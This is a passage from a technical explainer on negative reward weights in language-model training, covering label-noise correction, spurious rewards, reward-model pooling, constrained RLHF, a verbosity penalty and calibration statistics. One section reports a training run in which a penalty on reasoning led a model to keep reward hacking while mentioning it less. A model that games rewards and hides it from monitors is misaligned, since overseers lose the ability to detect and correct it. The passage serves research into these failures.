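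In simulations with known label errors, RW-DPO handled the detectable errors well. When the researchers reversed labels only where the true gap was at least 3.5 points, the method flagged 95% of the reversed labels and only 0.8% of the correct ones. The error in the direction of the learned preference fell from 0.150 to 0.092, compared with 0.078 for a fit to the correct labels.

The results were less impressive for other errors. With labels reversed at random, the total estimation error fell from 0.632 to 0.381, but the error in direction fell only from 0.383 to 0.378. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between scores, and most of the gain came from restoring the size of those gaps, which a larger reward weight could also do. When the mistakes depended on an irrelevant feature of the answers, the error in direction fell only from 0.591 to 0.566, while correct labels would have brought it to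 0.153. The model from the first round of training had already learned much of the bias, so it was poor at identifying which labels were wrong. Systematic errors of this kind are also the most likely to produce an anti-aligned proxy.

Luo and colleagues also tested RW-DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, using 19,852 comparisons and reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. They used a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of a model trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation on the original labels. PLC-DPO, a competing method, gives every pair at least some weight in the reversed direction.

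| Labels reversed | Ordinary training | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

RW-DPO kept its performance as the labels got worse, without reversing any of them. With the settings used here, even a label that the model contradicted completely would have a reliability of about 0.54. Such a pair's effect on training is close to zero but still in the direction of the original label.

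That caution was appropriate, because reversing all the flagged labels would have introduced at least as many errors as it removed. The method flagged about 30% of the reversed labels and 11–13% of the others, and only 24–50% of the flagged labels were wrong, depending on the error rate. Under the log-odds rule, flagged labels should have no weight when 50% of them are wrong and should keep a positive weight when 24% are wrong. RW-DPO also beat ordinary training when the researchers had reversed no labels, so some of its advantage came from correcting errors in the original data or from less aggressive training.

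### When rewarding wrong answers raised scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that rewarding a model for incorrect answers does not always make it worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards.

To build the incorrect reward, they sampled 64 answers to each training question and took the most common final answer. They kept only the questions where this answer was wrong, and then gave a reward of 1 to any response that reached it. For comparison, they also trained on rewards that depended on a coin toss or on whether the response put its answer in a box. The model began with 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and improved under every reward:

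| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Common wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Answer in a box | 13.8 points |

The result did not carry over to most other model families. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with the incorrect and random rewards, although some gained from correct ones. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, the Qwen model's score changed by −0.4 to 4.5 points with every reward except the one for correct answers.

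A developer who reversed a faulty reward, trained this Qwen model on it and saw a gain of 20 points might credit the reversal, but random rewards would have produced about the same gain. A convincing test of a reversed reward therefore needs a random-reward control and models from more than one family.

The covariance identity still holds, but it describes a policy that can change the probability of each answer separately. A real language model uses the same parameters for every question, so training it towards a wrong answer to one problem can also strengthen behaviours that help with others, such as finishing the calculation or stating a clear final answer. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons their incorrect reward might do this. The first is that many of the wrong answers were close to correct, so the reasoning behind them was mostly sound. The second is that a response could earn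 the reward only if it contained a final answer that the checking program could read.

Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it had no means of running it. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without code. Training on the incorrect reward raised the share with code to about 90%. Without any training, starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 15 points but lowered that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

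Code use cannot fully explain the gains. When the researchers rewarded common wrong answers only in responses without Python, the gain on MATH-500 was just as large, though gains on harder tests shrank. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports that a Llama model benefited from spurious rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though it almost never wrote code.

Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. This would explain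 why the gains nearly disappeared on newer problems.

The starting score may also have been too low, and some of the apparent learning may have been recovery from an unsuitable prompt. Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen model's initial accuracy depended heavily on the prompt, and that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise it substantially. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu included *Spurious Rewards* in a critique that compares the accuracies reported in several papers with official or standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

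Random rewards need a separate explanation, since they favour no answer on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability, for example to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can then rise by 0.1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002, which may strengthen habits that are already common. When they removed clipping, whether the model improved depended on chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, although it makes the model's answers less varied. They also found gains with random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.

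The revised abstract of Shao and colleagues, from February 2026, warns that large gains from random rewards can occur without "genuine capability improvements". More recent experiments suggest that memorised test questions are not the only cause. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more selective data. Both versions trained on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each source of answers:

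| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the quality of the rewarded answers cannot explain the whole difference. The prompt also mattered. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%, but without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. They conclude that training can bring out abilities a model already has, even when the reward carries no information about which answers are correct.

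The best runs make random rewards look more useful than they are. With answers from the earlier version, the later version reached 80% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average. A developer could not have known which of the 16 runs to keep without checking each run's answers against the correct ones.

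## Why can a reward model that is usually right receive a negative weight?

A reward model that usually prefers the better answer can still get a negative weight when a developer combines it with other signals, so a negative weight does not by itself show that the model is anti-aligned. One cause is shared error. If a weak model makes the same mistakes as a stronger one, subtracting the weak model's scores removes some of those mistakes from the total. The other cause is overshoot, where a score has risen past the level the developer wanted and a negative weight lowers it.

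### Cancelling a shared error

The logarithmic opinion pool in the ScienceQA test combined a reference policy with one reward model. A larger pool multiplies all its models' probabilities for an answer, each raised to its own weight:

π(y) ∝ p₁(y)^ω₁ · p₂(y)^ω₂ · … · p_m(y)^ω_m.

A reward model enters the pool as the distribution proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. Taking logarithms turns the product of distributions into a weighted sum, so pooling amounts to scoring each answer by adding the models' log-probabilities and rewards, each multiplied by its weight.

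Wang and colleagues worked out the best weights for prompts with one right and one wrong answer. Let L_i be model i's lead for the right answer, meaning its log-probability or score for the right answer minus that for the wrong one. The model is right when its lead is positive. The pool's lead is the weighted sum Z = ω₁L₁ + … + ω_mL_m. Suppose that, across prompts, the leads follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. Then Z is also normal, with mean ωᵀμ and variance ωᵀΣω, and the answer with the higher total is right with probability

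Φ(ωᵀμ / √(ωᵀΣω)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves this ratio unchanged, so we can fix the mean ωᵀμ at 1 and look for the smallest variance. At the minimum, Σω is proportional to μ, which gives

ω ∝ Σ⁻¹μ, with accuracy Φ(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)).

The same weights are best if the leads follow a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails.

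If the leads are uncorrelated, each model's weight is proportional to its mean lead divided by its variance, so only a model that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight. Correlation breaks that link. Suppose the first model's lead averages 1 and the second's averages 0.2, both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Alone, the first model is right on 84% of prompts and the second on 58%. The formula gives weights proportional to

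1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84 and 0.2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.60.

With these weights the pair is right 92% of the time, compared with only 74% with equal weights, which is worse than the first model alone. Subtracting the second model's lead removes a little signal and a lot of noise. The average of the weighted sum falls from 0.84 to 0.72, while its standard deviation falls from 0.84 to 0.51.

When the first model scores both answers equally, the second model's scores determine the outcome. On those prompts the second model's lead averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so it is right only 16% of the time. The second model is right on most prompts overall, but mainly on those where the first model's lead is already clear.

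The covariance identity from earlier also applies here. Once the first model is in the pool, the slope for the second model's weight is the covariance between the second model's score and the gold reward under the policy tilted by the first model. That covariance can be negative even when the covariance under the reference policy is positive.

The stronger the correlation, the more useful the second model becomes in reverse:

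| Correlation between leads | Weight on second model for each 1 on the first | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | 84.6% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 85.5% |
| 0.8 | −0.71 | 92.1% |
| 0.95 | −0.93 | 99.5% |

The second model's own accuracy is 58% in every row, so a negative weight makes sense only when its scores are combined with the first model's. A developer who took the weight of −0.71 as proof that the model was backwards and used its reversed scores alone would be right only 42% of the time.

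(These accuracies assume that the policy always gives the answer with the higher total. At a correlation of 0.8, a policy that sampled from the pool with weights of 2.33 and −1.67 would be right about 82% of the time.)

Shared error does not produce negative weights when the models are equally good. Take m models whose leads all have a mean and variance of 1, with correlation η between each pair. By symmetry, their best weights are equal and positive, and their combined accuracy is Φ(√(m/(1 + η(m − 1)))). Ten uncorrelated models would be right 99.9% of the time. With η = 0.5, accuracy falls to 91%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 92%. Ensembles of similar reward models are subject to this limit. Cancelling the common error requires a model that contains plenty of the error and relatively little of the signal.

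### Four language models on school mathematics

Wang and colleagues tried larger pools on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Their pool contained four small language models and no separate reward model. One of the four wrote up to 200 answers to each problem, and all four then scored every answer by its average log-probability per token, which avoids favouring short answers. The gold reward was 1 for a correct final number and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 problems, using the same calibration algorithm as for ScienceQA, and tested them on the other 1,119. They repeated the experiment with each model as the writer:

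| Model that wrote the answers | Weight on Gemma-3-1B | Weight on Qwen2-1.5B | Weight on Qwen3-0.6B | Weight on Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.04 | 2.55 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | −9.44 | −2.36 | 1.94 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −3.55 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.65 | 6.81 | 6.12 | 8.82 |

Four of the 16 weights are negative, although one of them is practically zero. Gemma's weight ranges from −9.44 to +4.65 and Qwen2's from −2.36 to +12.7, so the sign depends on which model wrote the answers. The weights alone don't show whether Gemma's scores were misleading about Qwen2's answers or were mildly informative and mostly useful for cancelling errors in Phi's scores.

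The next table gives average accuracy over pools of 20 to 200 answers per problem. In the last three columns the policy always returned the answer with the highest total:

| Model that wrote the answers | Single answer | Best best-of-n rule | Fitted weights | Σ⁻¹μ, ignoring correlations | Σ⁻¹μ, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% | 47.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.9% |
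| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% | 76.5% | 76.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 83.8% | 83.7% |

The best-of-n column is a demanding comparison because it shows the most accurate of five rules: following each of the four models alone, or following their simple sum. Fitted weights beat the most accurate rule by 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker writers. No method helped much when the writer was Phi, the strongest of the four. None of the comparisons required the fitted weights to be non-negative, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from negative weights.

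The last two columns come closer to testing the theory. Wang and colleagues took every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer in the calibration problems, estimated the means and covariances of the four models' leads, and set the weights to Σ⁻¹μ. They also tried a version that treats the leads as uncorrelated. Taking correlations into account raised accuracy by 5.8 points for Qwen2's answers, but for Gemma's it removed the whole benefit of having several answers to choose from.

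Wang and colleagues suspect that the covariance matrix for Gemma's answers was too close to having no inverse. Its condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, was 4,257, compared with 42 to 95 for the other three. For two models with equal variances, a condition number of 4,257 would mean a correlation of about 0.9995. The formula multiplies the difference between two such models' average leads by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation. This factor falls from 2,000 to 1,000 when the correlation falls from 0.9995 to 0.999, so a tiny error in the estimated correlation can change the weights greatly. The calibration algorithm avoids this problem because it never inverts the matrix.

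### The same dispute in forecasting

Forecasters have dealt with negative weights for decades. In 1969 Bates and Granger showed how to combine two unbiased forecasts to minimize the variance of the combined forecast's error. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, gives the general version, in which the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹1, where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the forecast errors and 1 is a list of ones. This is the formula for pooling models with every mean set to 1, scaled so that the weights add up to 1.

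Suppose two forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.25 and a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are 1.4 and −0.4, although both forecasts are unbiased and the second is only moderately worse. When the first forecast is too high, the second is probably too high by more, so the gap between them indicates which way to correct the first.

But the negative weight only reduces the variance of the error from 1 to 0.95. If the true correlation is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the best weight on the second forecast is zero, and a weight of −0.4 raises the variance to 1.09. Overestimating the correlation by 0.1 is therefore enough to make the combined forecast worse than the first forecast alone.

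Most forecasters avoid this risk by setting negative weights to zero. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) argue in *Too similar to combine?* that doing so has merits but isn't optimal. They find that negative weights emerge when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, which is also when the estimated weights vary most from sample to sample.

Most of the evidence in *Forecast combinations* supports caution about negative weights. In two comparisons from 1992, regressions with non-negative weights were at least as accurate and robust as a simple average, and better than regressions that allowed negative weights. Other studies found that ignoring correlations worked better than trying to estimate them.

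A result by Jagannathan and Ma helps explain why forbidding negative weights can work even when it looks wrong in theory. According to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025), requiring non-negative weights gives the same solution as shrinking some entries of the covariance matrix and then applying the ordinary formula. In the example with two forecasts, forbidding the weight of −0.4 is equivalent to lowering the covariance of the errors from 1.125 to 1 and the variance of the second forecast's error from 1.56 to 1.31. This correction is sensible if the sample estimate of the forecasts' shared error is too high.

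The same trade-off applies to reward models, but a developer who can afford more gold rewards can sample more answers and estimate the correlations better, whereas a forecaster has to wait for more history. The calibration data were good enough for correlations to help on Qwen2's answers but not on Gemma's.

### Braking at a target

A weight can also turn negative because a score has gone too high. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, start from the observation that a proxy stops being useful above a certain score. They give each reward r_i a target θ_i at that point and look for the policy closest to the reference policy whose average rewards hit the targets. This leads to the problem

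max over π, min over ξ: −KL(π‖p) + Σ_i ξ_i·(E_π[r_i] − θ_i).

Each ξ_i is a Lagrange multiplier that acts as the weight on reward i. The method learns this weight during training, raising it while the average reward is below its target and lowering it while the average is above.

A reward model can receive a negative weight only if its score has to equal a target, in which case the negative weight pushes the score back down when it goes over. If the score only has to be at least the target, the lowest possible weight is zero, and nothing stops the score from rising further as the other rewards improve. In the settings listed in the paper's appendix, the version with inequality constraints passes each multiplier through a sigmoid, which gives weights between 0 and 1, while the version with equality constraints uses the hyperbolic tangent, which gives weights between −1 and 1.

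A negative weight of this kind is temporary when there is only one reward, because the average score under a tilted distribution rises with the weight, and a target above the reference policy's average eventually requires a positive weight. With correlated rewards, however, a negative weight can be permanent. Suppose two rewards are jointly normal under the reference policy, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Tilting with weights β shifts their averages by Σβ, where Σ is their covariance matrix. Targets of 1 and 0.2 therefore require weights of Σ⁻¹(1, 0.2), or 2.33 and −1.67, the same numbers as in the example of two models. A weight of 1 on the first reward alone would reach the first target but raise the second reward's average to 0.8, so the second reward needs a negative weight to keep its average at 0.2.

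Moskovitz and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained to continue everyday conversations. They used two rewards. METEOR measures how closely a reply's wording matches that of a human's reply. The other reward is 1 if a classifier finds the same intent in both replies, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. They used an average of six automatic measures of word overlap and variety in place of a gold reward. When they trained on either reward alone without a KL penalty, this average rose and then fell. They fitted a surface to the results to find the best combination of targets.

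Over five runs per method, both the inequality and equality versions beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had chosen the fixed weights from ten trial runs. The equality version did slightly better than the inequality version, in which the intent reward rose past its target. That small difference is the experiment's only evidence for letting weights go negative. Accurate targets mattered, since moving them 10% up or down, or setting each one without regard to the other reward, gave worse results.

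In the equality version, the learned weight on METEOR sometimes swung back and forth during training. When training lasted three times as long, this version still held up better than PPO, but one of its three runs became unstable about two thirds of the way through, and its evaluation score dropped.

The evaluation score is also a poor measure of conversation quality. In one dialogue, a speaker is upset about being rejected by New York University. The equality version's reply, "What did you do?", scored 0.65, while PPO's scored 0.62. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the score because it fell when either reward was optimised too hard, and they did not intend it to represent human preferences.

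Dai and colleagues adapted this method to a single learned reward model when they tested a limit on the proxy score. The gold reward could still change because a target fixes only the average score, and many mixtures of answers have the same average.

### A penalty on wordiness

Developers can also choose a negative weight in advance and leave it fixed. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a prominent case from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They had people rate 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, then trained reward models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters to predict all five ratings. RewardBench needs a single score per answer, so they searched for the best way to add the ratings up:

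| Attribute | Weight, 340B model | Weight, 70B model | Correlation with helpfulness in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0.06 |

With these weights, the larger model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest result at the time. NVIDIA's documentation for that model, *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, recommends the same weights to anyone who wants a single score for each answer.

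Verbosity has a negative weight in both models, even though people rated wordier answers as very slightly more helpful. (That correlation pools all prompts, so it could differ among answers to the same prompt.) A likely reason is that verbosity ratings vary with other ratings. Wordy answers may tend to get higher ratings for complexity, which has a large positive weight, and the negative weight on verbosity offsets part of the resulting increase in reward.

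In one example from the instructions for raters, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. One answer is "No", and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." Both get full marks for correctness and coherence, but the short answer gets 4 for helpfulness and the long one gets 3. The long answer also gets 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, while the short one gets 0 for both. Under the 340-billion-parameter model's weights, the long answer would score 6.17 and the short one 6.00 if verbosity were left out. Including verbosity lowers the long answer's score to 5.51 and leaves the short one's unchanged. These totals use the human ratings, and the model's own predictions could differ.

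The penalty is also small enough for better content to outweigh it. An answer that is 2 points wordier loses 0.66, which it can make up by being 0.9 points more correct.

Because the researchers chose the weights to do well on RewardBench, the verbosity penalty may partly reflect that benchmark's choice of answers. For training with direct preference optimisation and PPO, they gave verbosity a weight of zero and scored answers with 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

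Another training method, SteerLM, uses a target for verbosity instead of a fixed weight. It trains a language model to produce answers with requested ratings, and requesting 2 out of 4 for both complexity and verbosity gave better answers than requesting 4. A fixed weight of −0.33 cannot express a preference for medium length, because it rewards a cut in verbosity from 1 to 0 as much as a cut from 4 to 3. Only a drop in the other ratings can penalize an answer for being too short.

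## What can go wrong with a negative weight, and what evidence would justify one?

A developer has good reason to use a negative weight when trusted gold rewards, measured on answers from the policy in use, show that the proxy's scores reliably fall as quality rises. Ordinary preference labels can't show this, because they may have caused the reversal. Even then, the inverted score has errors of its own, and the developer could often use the same gold rewards to repair the proxy.

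### The inverted score is also a proxy

A negative weight favours the answers that a reward model scores lowest. These may include good answers that were scored too low, along with bad answers that deserve their low scores, such as gibberish.

Suppose 49.5% of the reference policy's answers are good, with a gold reward of 1 and a proxy score of 0. Another 49.5% are poor, with a gold reward of 0 and a proxy score of 1. The remaining 1% are gibberish, which scores −1 on both. The covariance between proxy and gold is −0.23, so the proxy is clearly anti-aligned.

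| Reward weight β | Share of gibberish | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.49 |
| −1 | 4% | 0.66 |
| −1.5 | 7% | 0.69 |
| −3 | 28% | 0.41 |
| −5 | 75% | −0.50 |

If the weight is more negative than about −2.8, the policy is worse than the reference policy. The developer therefore has to calibrate the size of the weight as well as its sign, as with any other proxy.

Calibration can miss the problem if harmful answers are rare. A random sample of 200 answers has a 13% chance of containing no gibberish, and the estimated gold reward would then keep improving as the weight became more negative. The optional penalty on large weights in Wang and colleagues' algorithm gives some protection. Scoring a few deliberately bad answers, such as empty or garbled ones, also helps. If they get the lowest scores, a large negative weight will favour them.

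### Knowing what is wrong is not knowing what is right

Ruling out one wrong answer helps little when many answers are possible, as the earlier comparison of two, four and a thousand options showed. This objection to a negative weight is weaker when the reward model scores every answer, because its low scores can also be informative. If the gold reward falls linearly as the score rises, a correlation of −0.4 is as useful as one of +0.4, however many answers there are.

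But suppose a proxy gives a score of 1 to some bad answers that make up 0.1% of the reference policy's output, and 0 to everything else. The covariance between proxy and gold reward is negative, but a negative weight can at most remove that 0.1%. To check whether a negative weight could help more than this, a developer can look at the gold rewards of the answers the proxy scores lowest. The policy moves towards those answers as the weight becomes more negative, so a negative weight helps little if they are no better than average.

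### Prompts on which the proxy was right

If a proxy ranks answers backwards on only some prompts, giving those prompts a separate weight works better than using a single negative weight for all prompts, but it requires a way to recognise the affected prompts.

Suppose the proxy is backwards on 20% of prompts, and its covariance with the gold reward has the same size on every prompt. A detector catches 70% of the backwards prompts but also flags some of the others. Unflagged prompts always keep a positive weight. The table gives the initial gain in gold reward as a percentage of the gain with a perfect detector.

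| Other prompts flagged by mistake | Positive weight on flagged prompts | Zero weight on flagged prompts | Negative weight on flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 66% | 72% |
| 20% | 60% | 58% | 56% |

With the better detector, 64% of flagged prompts are actually backwards, so a negative weight on them helps. With the worse one, only 47% are, so ignoring the flags would be better. The developer needs gold rewards from the flagged group to know which case applies.

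### When the sign is wrong by accident

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an accidental sign error at OpenAI. Researchers were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone, using a reward model fitted to human choices, when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model learned to write negative text that stayed close to natural language.

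The account makes sense if the bug reversed the whole training signal, including the KL penalty, and then reversed the penalty a second time. The policy would then still be penalized for drifting away from natural language, and its objective would be −r minus the usual KL penalty, the same as with a negative reward weight.

The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues call this "maximally bad output". The reward model's accuracy made the problem worse, because the better it recognised unacceptable text, the more precisely it trained the policy to produce it.

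The KL penalty kept the text fluent but did not make it acceptable. The published sentiment runs aimed for a KL divergence of 10. If scores are normally distributed, that is enough to move the average score by √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations in either direction. With the same target, a policy trained with the wrong sign could have an average score so low that only about 4 in a million of the original model's answers would score lower.

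The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only afterwards. They suggest copying Toyota's andon cord, which workers can pull to stop a production line, so that any labeller could halt training. An automatic check would also work. If labellers compare the new policy's answers with the original model's, 20 comparisons are enough to expose a failure this severe. A policy as good as the original would win five or fewer of the 20 only 2% of the time.

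Deliberately negating a reward can introduce new sign errors. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to continuations without a full stop in the required range. Negating the whole reward would turn that penalty into a bonus, so a developer should negate only the learned score and leave such rules unchanged.

Doubt about the sign is also a reason to use a smaller weight. Suppose the gold reward changes in proportion to the weight, while the loss from drift grows with the square of the weight. A developer who gives an 80% chance to a covariance of −c and a 20% chance to +c should expect a covariance of −0.6c, so the best weight is 60% as large as it would be if the developer were certain of −c, and at even odds it is zero. If the proxy's lowest-scoring answers could be dangerous, more caution makes sense, because wrongly reversing the proxy could do far more harm than correctly reversing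 it would do good.

### Penalising a warning sign

Developers may also want to give a negative weight to a score that detects bad behaviour. The policy can then learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes signs of this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

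If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46, though someone who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement.

If the penalty had only reweighted the original answers, hacking would have fallen. Suppose 10% of those answers were hacks, and the penalty made the openly discussed ones less likely without changing anything else. By the time 36.4% of hacks were unmentioned, only 3.3% of answers would have been hacks. In the actual run, signs of hacking increased, probably because shortcuts still earned the task's own reward and the model could learn to take them without mentioning them. A calibration set from the reference policy would have made the penalty look useful, because talk of shortcuts was at first a good indicator that the model was taking them.

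In a comparable run after Google removed "thought visibility", the frequency of hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, but the evidence is only one small run and its comparison. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

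Developers can instead keep such a score for monitoring and penalise shortcuts they detect in the solution. NVIDIA's negative weight on verbosity carries less of this risk, because the developers wanted to reduce verbosity itself rather than some hidden behaviour it might indicate.

### Why preference labels cannot settle the sign

If someone swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in every pair of a dataset, a reward model trained on it would learn −r instead of r. It would be just as accurate on held-out pairs, because those labels would be swapped too. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the labels have the right sign.

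Giving each label its own reliability w, as Luo and colleagues do in RW-DPO, does not solve the problem. Their formula for the probability of a label is wP + (1 − w)(1 − P), where P is the model's probability for the reported preference. Replacing w with 1 − w and P with 1 − P does not change the result. For example, the formula gives 0.74 both when w = 0.9 and P = 0.8 and when w = 0.1 and P = 0.2. The labels therefore fit equally well whether most are right and the model agrees with them, or most are backwards and the model prefers the rejected answers. For the same reason, flipping every label and replacing every w with 1 − w does not change the fit.

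RW-DPO's starting point and its penalty on low reliabilities both favour trusting the labels, but neither is evidence that the labels are right. Even a minority of wrong labels can point the starting model in the wrong direction if the mistakes depend on some feature of the answers.

Luo and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that RW-DPO recovers the preference direction and the clear-cut errors if its first fit points roughly the right way. The proof does not require most labels to be correct. A small set of gold rewards could establish that starting direction, but it would not identify every wrong label. Even someone who knew every answer's true score could do that only if the gaps between the scores grew with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, to about 10 points for 20,000 comparisons.

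Gold rewards have to be better than the labels they are used to check. Wang and colleagues warn that their method can amplify bad behaviour when the calibration signal is misaligned, and they recommend gold or verifiable rewards. Human ratings may not be good enough. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments, labellers preferred the output of a model that mostly copied whole sentences to human-written summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Measured against such ratings, a proxy that rewarded good summaries in original words could look anti-aligned, and calibration would invert it.

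### How many gold labels it takes

In the ScienceQA test, with 200 calibration questions, the best weight changed sign near 40% accuracy. Suppose a proxy is right on 70 of 200 such questions, or 35%. The standard error is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 200) = 0.034,

or 3.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 42%. This includes 40%, so the data do not settle the sign. About 350 questions would be enough to exclude 40% if the observed accuracy stayed at 35%. With 200, the proxy would have to be right on no more than 66. A mistake this close to the threshold would usually be cheap, because the best weight there is near zero.

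For a graded score, the developer can test the correlation between proxy and gold rewards. It takes about 385 independent answers for an observed correlation of −0.1 to differ significantly from zero, since 1.96/√385 is about 0.1. If the true correlation is −0.1, a sample of that size has only a 50% chance of giving a significant result.

The last column of the table gives the improvement, in standard deviations of gold reward, from returning the lowest-scoring of 16 answers. The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed and linearly related to the gold reward.

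| True correlation | Answers for a 50% chance of detection | Answers for an 80% chance | Gain from inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 385 | 780 | 0.18 |
| −0.2 | 96 | 190 | 0.35 |
| −0.4 | 24 | 47 | 0.71 |

A reversal strong enough to be worth exploiting should show up in a fairly small sample. If the sign is still uncertain after several hundred labels, setting the weight to zero loses little.

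These numbers are for independent answers, and answers to the same prompt are not fully independent once the developer subtracts the prompt's average. Two answers to a prompt give only one independent comparison, and four give three. Matching 385 independent answers therefore takes 385 prompts with two answers each, or about 129 prompts with four.

Collecting more answers per prompt cannot make up for having too few prompts if the proxy behaves differently from one prompt to another. Suppose the correlation averages −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts. Even with unlimited answers to each prompt, it would take about 62 prompts for an observed average of −0.1 to differ significantly from zero.

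Noise in the gold rewards further increases the number of answers needed to detect a negative correlation. If the gold rewards correlate at 0.7 with the quality they are meant to measure, and their errors are random, a true correlation of −0.1 appears as −0.07, and detecting it takes about twice as many answers.

Searching for groups of prompts with negative correlations also produces false positives. If a useless proxy has no correlation with quality in any of 20 groups, and the developer applies the usual two-sided 5% test to each, the chance that at least one group shows a significant negative correlation is about 40%. The developer should confirm the sign on new prompts from a group before using a negative weight for it.

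### When conditions change after calibration

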